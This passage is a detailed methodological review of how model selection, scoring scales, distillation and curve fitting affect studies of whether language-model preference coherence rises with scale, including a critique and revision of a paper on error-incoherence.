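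Standard errors clustered by question measure how much the result would change if the same models answered different questions, but not how much it would change with different models. If one vendor's large model happened to be unusually irrational, that would affect its answers to all six questions, and the standard errors would not include this source of uncertainty. They therefore apply only to these particular models, whereas the paper's conclusion is about what happens as models become larger.

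A regression in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the questions as a random sample and the models as fixed. This is right for deciding whether GPT-4 is more rational than GPT-4o, but a claim about model size also needs random terms for the vendors, including one for how much the effect of size varies between them.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six models can tell their own words from a user's. It treated each run as an independent participant, with 200 runs per condition, and concluded that performance depends on a model's active parameters and not on its total. But the two counts differ for only one of the six, the mixture-of-experts model Llama 4, and the other five include two pairs of same-sized models. With only one model whose counts differ, more runs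 cannot separate the effect of active parameters from that of total parameters.

The simplest test of a general claim using Bini and colleagues' data would start by calculating the difference between the large and the small model for each of the four vendors. For a t-test on these differences to be significant at the 5% level, their average must be more than 3.18 standard errors from zero. A sign test cannot produce a p-value below 0.125, even if all four differences have the same sign.

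## How the selection of models shapes the trend

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested ten models in June 2026 and concluded that coherence does not rise with scale. Different subsets of their results show coherence rising with scale, falling or doing neither, so the trend a study finds depends heavily on how its models were chosen.

### The parametric variation study

Ajayi and colleagues started from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. For each outcome, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three less attractive and three more attractive versions, making a seven-tier ladder with the original in the middle. In the ladder built from "A human is happy for ten minutes", the lowest tier describes a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest describes a happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked whether each of 146 ladders had a clear order and changed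 only the intended property at each step, and 100 passed.

The models then compared every tier with the same 30 statements from other topics, such as an alligator being saved from death. They made each comparison 20 times, ten in each order. This gives 3,000 curves per model. Each curve shows how often the model picked each of a ladder's seven tiers over one statement. The coherence score is strict monotonicity, the share of curves that never fall from one tier to the next. For example, GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, failed on happiness against the alligator because its curve fell from the third tier to the fourth and from the sixth to the seventh.

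The results table has 16 configurations of ten models. Strict monotonicity averages 59.5% and ranges from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. The conclusion about scale comes mainly from OpenAI's three GPT-5.4 models.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 20.2 |
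| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 17.3 |

Mini, the middle model, scores highest in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not track parameter count and that reasoning matters more than scale, since Nano with reasoning beats both larger models without it. OpenAI has not published the three models' sizes, so they are ordered by their place in the product line. The result also depends on how the models are scored, because their accuracy at choosing the better of two tiers from the same ladder rises from Nano to Standard.

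The finding about reasoning depends even more on the sample. Three models from outside OpenAI ran with reasoning both off and on. Turning reasoning on raised the score of Opus 4.6 by 4.1 points and that of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super by 2.1, but lowered that of GLM-4.5 by 8.8. The average change for these three models was about −1 point, compared with +23 for the GPT-5.4 models. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.4 dominates their configurations and that the pattern may be specific to it.

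### Opposite trends from one table

Four of the models are open, have had post-training and ran with reasoning off. The two small ones are Ministral 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters, with 12 billion active for each token, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). GLM-4.5 has 355 billion, with 32 billion active, according to *GLM-4.5* (2025). The table compares these four with other selections, on the assumption that GPT-5.4 Standard and Opus 4.6 have more than 8 billion parameters.

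| Models, from smallest to largest | Strict monotonicity (%) | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B, Llama 8B, Nemotron, GLM-4.5, all with reasoning off | 58.2, 60.0, 71.9, 79.5 | Rise |
| The same four, with reasoning on where available | 58.2, 60.0, 74.0, 70.7 | Rise, then fall |
| The same four, with GLM-4.5's base version | 58.2, 60.0, 71.9, 10.1 | Rise, then steep fall |
| Ministral 3B, Llama 8B, GPT-5.4 Standard, all with reasoning off | 58.2, 60.0, 41.3 | Fall at the top |
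| Ministral 3B, Llama 8B, Opus 4.6, all with reasoning off | 58.2, 60.0, 76.0 | Rise |

In the first row, strict monotonicity rises by 10.3 points per tenfold increase in total parameters, with a correlation of 0.99 and a p-value of 0.012. With active parameters instead, the slope is 22.1 points and the p-value is 0.07. In the last two rows, the trend rises or falls depending on which company's large closed model is included.

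The first row shows only that the same measurements can support the opposite conclusion; it does not refute Ajayi and colleagues. Four models would rise in order by chance one time in 24, and the results contain many sets of four, so a p-value calculated after searching them means little. The four models also come from four developers, so any difference in size is also a difference in company, data and training.

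GPT-5.4 Standard's low score is enough to reject the idea that a large model is always more coherent than a small one. Coherence could still rise with size on average despite several such exceptions, and ten models from six companies are too few to show whether it does. On their website, Ajayi and colleagues conclude more cautiously that size alone does not seem to determine coherence.

A study can show how much its result depends on particular models. *DV-Lens* (2026), for instance, correlates a measure of models' internal complexity with their benchmark scores across 48 models. It then recalculates the correlation 17 times, leaving out a different model family each time, and reports the range. This shows whether the trend depends on one family, but not how it would change if the sample included models from other companies.

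### How models enter a sample

Price and access strongly influence which models a study tests. Ajayi and colleagues spent about $2,750 on their experiment. Llama 3.1 8B cost $0.96, while Opus 4.6 with reasoning cost $924 for the same questions. The base version of GLM-4.5 had to run on eight rented high-end processors, and its score for ranking tiers within a ladder is missing because the processors were unavailable. A team with less money would probably test many small models and few large ones, or run the large ones only with reasoning off.

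Models can also drop out of a study because nobody has measured their capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combines benchmark results into a single capability scale and finds that laboratories and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks than other models. The median standard error of the capability scores is 0.187 for the least capable fifth of models and 0.084 for the most capable fifth. A study that requires precise scores therefore loses mostly weak and obscure models. If it keeps them, the scores on its horizontal axis are noisiest at the lower end.

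Companies withdraw old models, but anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it. In October 2025, Anthropic retired the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in *Utility Engineering*, while the Llama 2 models from the same study are still available. A new study that adds old models to widen its range will therefore include mostly open ones, so comparing its old and new models partly means comparing open models with closed ones. The bias could be worse if companies keep the old models that customers found dependable and withdraw the erratic ones. The old models still available would then be unusually coherent, and the trend over time would look too flat.

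Mixing base models with post-trained ones can reverse a trend. The base version of GLM-4.5 scores 10.1% and the post-trained version 79.5%, although they are the same size. Using the base version in the set of four changes the slope from +10.3 to −15.3 points per tenfold increase in parameters. In most samples, the error would go the other way, because companies sell their largest closed models only after post-training, while small open models often come in both forms. If a study includes the base versions of the small models, the effect of post-training looks like an effect of size.

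Some of the gap between the two versions of GLM-4.5 may come from the method, because Ajayi and colleagues read the base model's probabilities directly instead of asking it to choose. With 20 choices, two tiers can easily have the same win rate, and a tie passes the test. Exact probabilities are almost never equal, so if the test used them unrounded, even a tiny drop would count as a failure. The base model did respond to the ladders, since a less strict test found a significant trend in 87.4% of its curves.

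### Configurations counted as models

Two configurations of a model share their pretraining and usually most of their post-training. Counting them as two models makes the sample look larger than it is. A correlation has to exceed about 0.50 to be significant with 16 independent models, but 0.63 with ten.

The extra configurations also change how much weight each company gets. GPT-5.4 accounts for three of the ten models but six of the 16 configurations, so a line fitted to all 16 would give OpenAI's models more influence just because all three have a reasoning switch.

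Testing each model in its best setting can create a trend that is not due to scale. In this study, most of the larger models could reason, but Ministral 3B and Llama 3.1 8B could not. If reasoning helps, choosing the best setting raises scores mainly for the larger models. Running every model with reasoning off avoids this problem, but it excludes models whose reasoning cannot be turned off and tests the large models in a setting few customers use. A study can keep both settings if its regression includes a term for reasoning and treats configurations of the same model as related.

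"Reasoning on" may still mean different things for different models. Ajayi and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to 150 or 200 output tokens with reasoning on, but allowed the other reasoning models 3,000. The lower limit could explain some of the difference between OpenAI's models and the rest.

### Restricted range

Many studies test only the leading models because those interest readers most. The models then differ little in capability, and the correlation with coherence is weaker than it would be across the whole market. Statisticians call this range restriction. If r is the correlation across all models, and u is the standard deviation of capability in the sample divided by the standard deviation across all models, the correlation in the sample is

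r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If capability and coherence are measured in units of their standard deviations across the full range of models, the trend line has slope r and the scatter around it has variance 1 − r². Selecting models from a narrower range of capability changes neither the line nor the scatter, but it reduces the variance that comes from the line from r² to r²u², where u is the standard deviation of capability among the selected models. The total variance of coherence is then 1 − r² + r²u², and the correlation is ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²).

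Suppose the correlation is 0.70 across all models and a study covers half the usual spread of capability. The formula gives

0.70 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.25) = 0.44

With ten independent models, the 95% interval around 0.44 runs from about −0.26 to 0.84, so this correlation is not significantly different from zero. A correlation of 0.44 would need 21 models to reach significance. A flat plot of ten leading models is therefore compatible with a strong trend across the market.

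Choosing models by their capability distorts the slope less than the correlation. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, this selection does not bias the slope, although halving the spread of capability doubles the slope's standard error. A study of leading models should therefore report the slope with a confidence interval rather than rely on the correlation.

Real data follow the formula fairly well. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses the scores of people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. The correlation between the tests is 0.66 for everyone and 0.43 for those who scored above 1,200 on the SAT. SAT scores in the selected group have 51% of the full group's spread, and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.41 for that spread.

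The chapter also shows that choosing only people from the two ends of the range inflates the correlation. Likewise, a study that compares a few tiny models with a few leading ones, and skips the middle, will find a stronger correlation than one that samples evenly. One or two extreme models can also change the correlation substantially. Ajayi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between strict monotonicity and a second score, which measures how well a formula based on the tiers predicts choices it was not fitted to. The correlation recalculated from their figures is 0.64 without the GLM-4.5 base model, and 0.41 without both that model and GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning off.

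Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the correlation across the whole market. To do this, they need the spread of capability among all models. They can take it from a public index, since far more models have a capability score than a coherence score. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* describes the same situation at Austrian medical schools, where every applicant has an entrance exam score but only those admitted have later results.

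This correction assumes that researchers selected models by the capability score itself. Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, point out that selection is nearly always indirect, or based on something related to the score. For language models, this might be popularity, price or release date. When selection is indirect, this correction usually leaves the correlation too low. Le and Schmidt test a better method, but it assumes that selection affects the outcome only through the ability that the score measures. This would be false if researchers picked models that were popular partly because their answers are consistent.

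### Excluding models for their answers

Choosing models by coherence biases the slope, unlike choosing them by capability. Suppose a study tests three models at each of three sizes, and coherence rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in size.

| Size | Coherence scores | Average | Average without scores below 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 40, 50, 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 10 billion | 50, 60, 70 | 60 | 65 |
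| 100 billion | 60, 70, 80 | 70 | 70 |

If the team excludes every model that scores below 55 as too erratic to analyse, the slope falls from 10 to 5. The same rule applies to all sizes, but it removes two small models, one medium model and no large ones, leaving only the most coherent small model.

*Utility Engineering* has an exclusion of this kind in its analysis of how models value future money. Mazeika and colleagues asked each model to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000 after a year, a dollar received in a year was worth 50 cents now. These values form a discount curve. The team measured how closely it followed an exponential curve, which falls by the same percentage every month, and a hyperbolic curve, which falls quickly at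 first and then more slowly.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded from the main analysis models whose answers did not produce a consistent discount curve. Among the remaining models, they found that the hyperbolic curve fits better as MMLU accuracy rises, while the exponential curve fits worse. The exclusion is related to the outcome, since a model with erratic answers would probably fit either curve badly.

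If most of the excluded models were weak, the weak models that remain have unusually orderly curves, so the improvement in the hyperbolic fit from weak to strong models looks smaller than it would with every model included. The exclusion may also make the worsening of the exponential fit look larger, or could even create it, because the excluded models would have added large errors at the weak end.

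The same paper compares how GPT-4o values different lives, and leaves out any person or group for which a smooth curve fits the model's values poorly. This exclusion doesn't select among models, but it makes the curve seem to apply more widely than it does.

Studies often exclude models that fail to follow the answer format. This can distort the trend, because small models fail more often and those that fail may also have the least orderly preferences. Dropping individual answers can have a similar effect. Ajayi and colleagues leave out replies from which they cannot read a choice, so if a model reached the token limit while reasoning, the comparisons that needed the most thought would be the most likely to be left out.

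A safer approach is to report the failure rate for every model and fit the trend twice, once with the lowest plausible scores for the excluded models and once with the highest. In the invented example, where the three excluded models would have scored between 0 and 55, the slope is 25 if all three score 0 and about 6.7 if all three score 55. The range is wide, but both slopes are positive, so excluding the models cannot have created the rise.

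### Distilled models

An experiment on the effect of size would train every model separately and in the same way. Developers often use distillation instead, training a small model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). These outputs may be finished answers or the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The student's behavior therefore depends partly on its teacher, so comparing models within such a family does not isolate the effect of size.

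*Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral removed the less important parts of a 24-billion-parameter model, Mistral Small 3.1, to make a 14-billion-parameter model, which it then trained to imitate the original. Mistral repeated the process to make versions with 8 and 3 billion parameters. The smallest base model has an eighth of the original's parameters but scores 70.7 on MMLU, against 81.0 for the original. On a mathematics benchmark, it scores higher than the original, 60.1 to 55.8. A plot of coherence against size for these models would show how much coherence models keep when they are shrunk, rather than how much they gain from being larger.

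In other families, the training method changes partway up the range of sizes. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba distilled the six smaller Qwen3 models from the two largest, which have 32 and 235 billion parameters. Suppose coherence rises by 5 points per tenfold increase in size, and distillation adds another 5 points to each distilled model. A line fitted to the six dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token), of which only the 32-billion-parameter one was not distilled, would have a slope of 2.9 points per tenfold increase. If distillation added more than about 12 points, the slope would be negative. Because this distillation was part of post-training, the Qwen3 base models are better suited to a study of size.

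Training models with a larger model as the teacher remains common. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) reports that the company trained both models on a trillion tokens, with the next-larger Nemotron 3 model as the teacher.

Student models can acquire their teachers' values as well as their skills. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gave teachers opposing opinions and then trained students on the teachers' answers to unrelated tasks. On average, all three students moved towards the opinions of whichever teacher they learned from. *Imprinting* (2026) did something similar with teachers that were more or less willing to accept harm. All three students of a Qwen3 teacher took on its attitude, but the effect was weaker and less regular with a Mistral teacher. If coherence passes to students in the same way, a distilled small model will be more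 coherent than one trained separately, and the trend with size will look too flat.

Ajayi and colleagues go further and suggest that distillation itself might make a student more coherent than its teacher. If OpenAI distilled GPT-5.4 Mini from Standard, this would explain why Mini scores higher. But Nano, which is even smaller and would presumably also be a student, scores 16 points below Standard with reasoning off and about the same as Standard with reasoning on.

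Other research on distillation gives the idea mixed support. *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (2025) finds that students concentrate on their teacher's most probable outputs, which could make their choices more decisive. In contrast, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) finds that most successful students become less confident overall while their predictions improve. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) finds that the answers of 20 students trained from one teacher varied only negligibly more than the teacher's. All three studies measure how spread out a model's outputs are, not whether its choices between different pairs of options are consistent with one another, so they bear only indirectly on strict monotonicity.

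A direct test would train copies of one small model on a larger model's outputs, on the outputs of a model their own size, or on the same amount of ordinary text. If distillation itself raises coherence, both groups with a teacher should outscore the group without one, and the students should outscore their teachers. If only the larger model's students improve, and none outscores its teacher, they are more likely to have inherited its coherence. The experiment would need several teachers and student sizes, since *Imprinting* found that the effect varies between teacher-student pairs.

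Researchers could run a first test with fewer resources by giving the ladders to the base version of Mistral Small 3.1 and the three base models that Mistral made by shrinking it, scoring all four in the same way. The published scores cannot replace this comparison because Ministral 3B scored 58.2% with reasoning off, while a larger Mistral model scored 59.8% with reasoning on. The larger model also may not be the version that Mistral shrank. Ajayi and colleagues call it Mistral Small 3.1 in their text, but the results table lists a release numbered 2603.

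## Choosing the coherence score and fitting the curve

Two analysts who test the same models on the same questions can report different trends if they score coherence on different scales or fit different lines or curves to the points.

### Percentages, log-odds and logarithms

Most coherence scores are percentages. An analyst can plot them directly, take their logarithm, or convert them to log-odds (logits), ln[p/(1 − p)]. A rise from 98% to 99% and a rise from 60% to 61% are both one percentage point, but in log-odds the first is a step of 0.70, because it halves the model's failures, and the second is a step of 0.04, because it removes only one failure in forty.

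If a larger model has fewer preference cycles than a smaller one in both family A and family B, the scale used for the coherence score determines which family improves faster.

| Family | Cycle rate | Percentage points | Log-odds | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% to 15% | −5 | −0.35 | −0.12 |
| B | 2% to 1% | −1 | −0.70 | −0.30 |

Family A improves five times as much in percentage points, but only half as much in log-odds. Percentage points are more useful to a customer who loses money on every cycle, and logarithms to a developer who wants to know what share of the remaining cycles a larger model removes.

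Changing the scale of the coherence score can reverse the sign of a slope. If models with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters have cycle rates of 4%, 20%, 30% and 3%, the best-fitting line rises by 0.7 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. A line fitted to the logarithms of the rates falls by about 4.5% per tenfold increase. The points don't lie near a straight line on either scale, so neither slope describes them well.

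Logarithms are also undefined at zero. If a model produces no cycles in 4,000 triads (sets of three options), analysts often count half a cycle instead, which gives a rate of 0.0125%. With 400 triads, the same rule gives 0.125%, one unit higher on a base-10 log scale, although the model may be just as consistent. Logistic regression on the number of cycles avoids this problem because it works with counts of zero. It needs an extra term for the variation between models, or it will treat every triad as independent.

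### Random baselines

Random choices produce cycles in a quarter of triads, which is also close to the highest rate possible for a large set of options. In every triad without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two, and an option with w wins does so in w(w − 1)/2 triads. With n options,

number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

The number of cyclic triads is highest when every option wins equally often. For an odd number of options n, the share of triads with a cycle is then (n + 1)/[4(n − 2)], which is 50% for five options but only 25.8% for 101. Random answers produce cycles in 25% of triads on average, so a cycle rate of 5% is a fifth of the way from a perfect ranking to random choice. Dividing each rate by 25% gives a score of 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for random answers.

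The cycle rate expected from random answers can depend on how cycles are counted. GPT-4o's cycle rate of 2.5% is about a thirteenth of the 33% random baseline in *Utility Engineering*, but it would be a tenth of a 25% baseline. A study can find its own baseline by running random answers through the same software as the models' answers.

Other scores have very different baselines. Random guessing correctly predicts 50% of held-out choices. With seven tiers and 20 choices for each, a model that picked at random would pass a strict monotonicity test on only about 0.2% of curves. A score of 60% is therefore poor for predicting held-out choices but far above chance for strict monotonicity.

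### Ceilings

A coherence score can no longer separate models once most of them score close to the maximum. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), for example, fitted utility functions predict held-out choices for seven models, with average accuracy ranging from 93.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 95.6% for Qwen3.6 Plus. Qwen3.5 9B, with 9 billion parameters, scores 93.6%, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.2, which has over 600 billion.

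The study set aside between 459 and 701 pairs in each of its four subject areas. If the pairs are independent, each model's average has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. The seven models' averages have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so roughly 30% of the variance between them would be sampling noise.

Accuracy depends more on the subject of the outcomes than on the model. It averages 98.6% for outcomes about religions and 92.1% for political policies, a gap three times as large as the one between the best and worst models. The religion outcomes give a number of people saved, from one to 1,000, and a model that mostly follows the number is easy to predict. Policies have no such obvious order. The rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility is even closer to its maximum, averaging 0.9998, which leaves almost no room to detect a trend with scale.

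A ceiling on the score also flattens the fitted curve. If small models improve while large ones stay at 95%, coherence appears to stop rising with scale, even if harder questions would still separate the large models. Converting the scores to log-odds magnifies the noise near the top as much as the differences between models. It is better to ask about options closer in value or to use a more demanding test, such as strict monotonicity.

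### Error-incoherence as a ratio

Error-incoherence is harder to interpret than a percentage of consistent answers because it is a ratio of two quantities that both change with scale. Hägele and colleagues gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The bias term is the error of the model's average answer, and the variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. For multiple-choice questions, the main results use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, for both bias and variance. A version based on squared differences gave similar results and is easier to calculate by hand.

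Suppose the right answer is A, and a model answers A 18 times and B 12 times. Its average answer is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the bias term is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The squared distance from this average is 0.32 for each A and 0.72 for each B, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48. The error is 0.32 + 0.48 = 0.80, and the error-incoherence is 0.48/0.80 = 0.60.

It is no accident that 0.60 is also the model's accuracy. If a model gives one particular wrong answer in a share q of its replies and the right answer otherwise, the error is 2q and the variance is 2q(1 − q), so the ratio is 1 − q. On any one question of this kind, a model that becomes more accurate automatically has a higher error-incoherence. Over many questions, the ratio is

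error-incoherence = 1 − Σq² / Σq

The ratio describes how errors are spread over questions and replies, so a study has to report the amount of error separately. For example, a model that gets every question wrong 20% of the time scores 0.8, while a model that always gets the same fifth of the questions wrong and the rest right scores 0, although both are 80% accurate.

The ratio can rise while a model becomes more consistent. For example, a small model might have a bias term of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one 0.05 for each.

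| Model | Bias term | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Large | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The large model's answers vary half as much, but its error-incoherence is twice as high because its bias fell by more. More generally, let the bias term fall with model size N as B × N^(−β) and the variance as V × N^(−γ). Then

variance / bias² = (V/B) × N^(β − γ)

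If bias and variance scale as power laws in model size, let β and γ be the rates at which they fall. Error-incoherence rises with size exactly when β is greater than γ, so that bias falls faster than variance. The log-odds of error-incoherence are the logarithm of the ratio of variance to bias, so they follow a straight line against log size, with a slope of β − γ. Plotting bias and variance separately shows whether a rise comes from more variance or less bias.

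The ratio also becomes unstable when a model makes few errors, so the best models tend to have the least reliable scores. With a variance of 0.006 and a bias term of 0.004, the ratio is 0.60. If noise lowers the bias term to 0.002, the ratio rises to 0.75, and if noise raises it to 0.006, the ratio falls to 0.50.

### Reasoning length

The study's strongest results concern reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by a model's average reasoning length, divided them into groups of equal size, and calculated error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with length for Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also rose with the number of actions on SWE-bench, where models fix bugs in real software.

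Models reason longer on hard questions, so a link between reasoning length and error-incoherence could mean only that their answers vary more when a question is hard. To check, the team split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The half with longer reasoning had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. This comparison holds the model and the question constant, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the gap.

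Error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the models had a larger reasoning budget, so a link between longer reasoning and less consistent answers doesn't show that one causes the other. A model may reason longer on the attempts in which it gets lost, and those attempts may end in more varied answers. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers also lowered error-incoherence, because it reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

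### Model size

The results for size are weaker and mixed. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on 5,700 MMLU questions, grouped by how long the largest of these models reasoned about them. Accuracy improved with size in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, a trend the team describes as noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. The pattern on GPQA was similar.

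Gemma 3 and Llama 3 do not reason by default, so the team prompted them to work step by step. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence trended upwards with size for Gemma 3 and Qwen3 but not for Llama 3. If size had no effect, at least two of the three families would still show an upward trend by chance half of the time. Alibaba distilled only the smaller Qwen3 models, so the step up to the largest one changes the training method as well as the size.

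On GPQA, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 sometimes gave replies that the software could not parse, and the team recorded these as equal probabilities for all options. A model whose replies were all unparseable would have no variance and therefore an error-incoherence of 0. If the smallest models failed most often, this rule could make them look too consistent and create part of any rise in error-incoherence with model size.

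Errors in the answer key could explain some of the fall on easy questions. The calculation assumes that every key is correct, so if a model consistently gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key, its error is counted entirely as bias. Suppose 2 of 100 easy questions have wrong keys. A small model gives a wrong answer 10% of the time and a large one 1% of the time, so on the two faulty questions their answers are marked wrong 90% and 99% of the time. The formula for many questions then gives 0.78 for the small model and 0.33 for the large one, which is lower because most of the large model's answers that are marked wrong are actually correct.

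A separate experiment isolates size much better. The team trained small networks, with 47 thousand to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. All learned from the same 20,000 example paths. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the target, and their bias fell much faster than their variance, so error-incoherence rose with size.

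This comes close to the causal estimand, but for a very simple task. The largest network has about 1/6,400 as many parameters as the largest Qwen3 model tested. Its variance also has a different meaning, because it comes from different starting points rather than repeated answers to one question. The networks always took their most probable step, so repeating a path from the same start would give the same result.

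The last piece of evidence is a survey that one of the authors published in 2023. Four people listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, organisations and AI models. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, described as how well a single consistent set of goals explains an entity's behaviour. The entities that seemed more intelligent to one group seemed less coherent to the other. These rankings are eleven people's opinions, based on a broader idea of coherence, and do not measure error-incoherence.

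### Sorting questions by difficulty

The way the study sorted its questions could also create opposite trends for easy and hard ones. The study grouped questions by the reasoning length of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which is also the largest model in the plot. Since error-incoherence rises with a model's own reasoning length, the group with the longest reasoning contains the questions on which this model in particular is most inconsistent.

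Suppose size has no effect, and every model has an error-incoherence of 0.70 on the fifth of questions where it reasons longest, 0.30 on the fifth where it reasons least, and 0.50 on average. If a small model's reasoning lengths correlate at 0.6 with those of a larger reference model, it will score about 0.62 on the reference model's hardest fifth and 0.38 on its easiest. Because of this regression to the mean, error-incoherence appears to rise with size on hard questions, from 0.62 to 0.70, and to fall on easy ones, from 0.38 to 0.30.

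The study's own results have the same pattern, though it is unclear how much of it regression to the mean explains. One check would be to sort the questions by the smallest model's reasoning length. If regression to the mean were responsible, both lines would tilt the other way. A cleaner design would group the questions using a model from another family, or sort them by half of the answers and calculate the scores from the other half.

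Choosing the groups after seeing the results also risks mistaking noise for a trend. Five difficulty groups, three model families and two benchmarks give 30 slopes, and some will be positive by chance.

### The criticism and the revision

The study first appeared in January 2026. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (February 2026) accuses it of selective emphasis. The study's original abstract stated that "in several settings, larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller models". The critic accepts this as technically true but points out that in most experiments error-incoherence fell with size or stayed the same. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of five difficulty groups and rose slightly in the hardest. The rises for Qwen3 look like noise to the critic.

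The critic also objects to the score itself. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely "incoherent", but that wouldn't reassure someone worried about its goals, since it hardly ever fails. A rock would be perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. The small networks in the optimizer experiment have a high bias because they lack the ability to reach the target, so their bias is little evidence of whether a capable system would pursue the wrong goal.

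Most of the dispute concerns extrapolation. The paper predicts that the failures of very capable AI systems will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. The critic thinks that no result from models this small could support a prediction about superintelligence, even if every slope had gone in the predicted direction. The paper also argues that systems that optimise a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems. The critic replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet developers build them by training them to write it.

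One of the paper's authors replied that the team agreed with some of these points and was preparing an update. The author conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The study did not measure how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single long answer fit together. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

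By April 2026, Hägele and colleagues had revised the paper and adopted the term "error-incoherence", but they changed the claims less than the name. They kept the sentence about larger models that the critic quoted from the abstract, the argument about dynamical systems, and the survey. The revised paper describes larger systems as "sometimes" more incoherent in one heading but "often" more incoherent in the overview below it.

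The critic has the better case on model size, because the only clear and well-controlled rise comes from networks trained on a toy task. The result for reasoning length is much stronger, and the critic does not dispute it. The new name makes readers less likely to mistake a share of error for a lack of stable goals.

### Straight lines, curves and plateaus

Even with a good score, the shape of the curve is often uncertain. Suppose models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters have cycle rates of 12%, 7% and 4.5%. An analyst could fit a straight line against log size, a power law in which each tenfold increase in size removes the same share of cycles, or a power law that levels off at a floor. The table shows each curve's predictions for larger models.

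| Curve | 1 trillion parameters | 10 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.3% | −3.4% |
| Power law | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Power law with a floor of 2% | 3.3% | 2.6% |

All three curves pass within one percentage point of the data, but they have different implications for whether scale can eliminate cycles. The straight line reaches zero just above a trillion parameters and then predicts an impossible negative rate. The ordinary power law approaches zero slowly, and the curve with a floor never falls below 2%. That last curve has three adjustable numbers, so it fits three points exactly whether or not a floor exists.

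Researchers who study scaling laws, which predict a model's error from its size and training data, have much more experience fitting curves. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 reported a fitted law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 provided analysis code. Among the papers that gave the number of data points, the smallest fit used four and most used fewer than 50.

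Li and colleagues then refitted three sets of training results in different ways to find out which choices matter. Removing all models above about 100 million parameters greatly changed the predicted best balance between model size and amount of training text. When they started the computer's search from the coefficients of a well-known law that DeepMind published in 2022, it returned almost exactly that law, but a search from 4,500 different starting points found another law that fitted the same data better. An analyst who starts from the expected law may therefore get it back and miss a better fit.

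They also advise against the common shortcut of taking logarithms of a power law and fitting a straight line, because this exaggerates errors at small values. For cycle rates, the shortcut gives a lot of influence to the most coherent models, whose rates are based on the fewest observed cycles. If a model's true rate is 1%, a test of 400 triads will produce about four cycles, and getting two or eight instead would halve or double the estimate.

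### Influential models and weights

The largest and smallest models have the most influence on a slope. Statisticians measure this influence as leverage:

leverage = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

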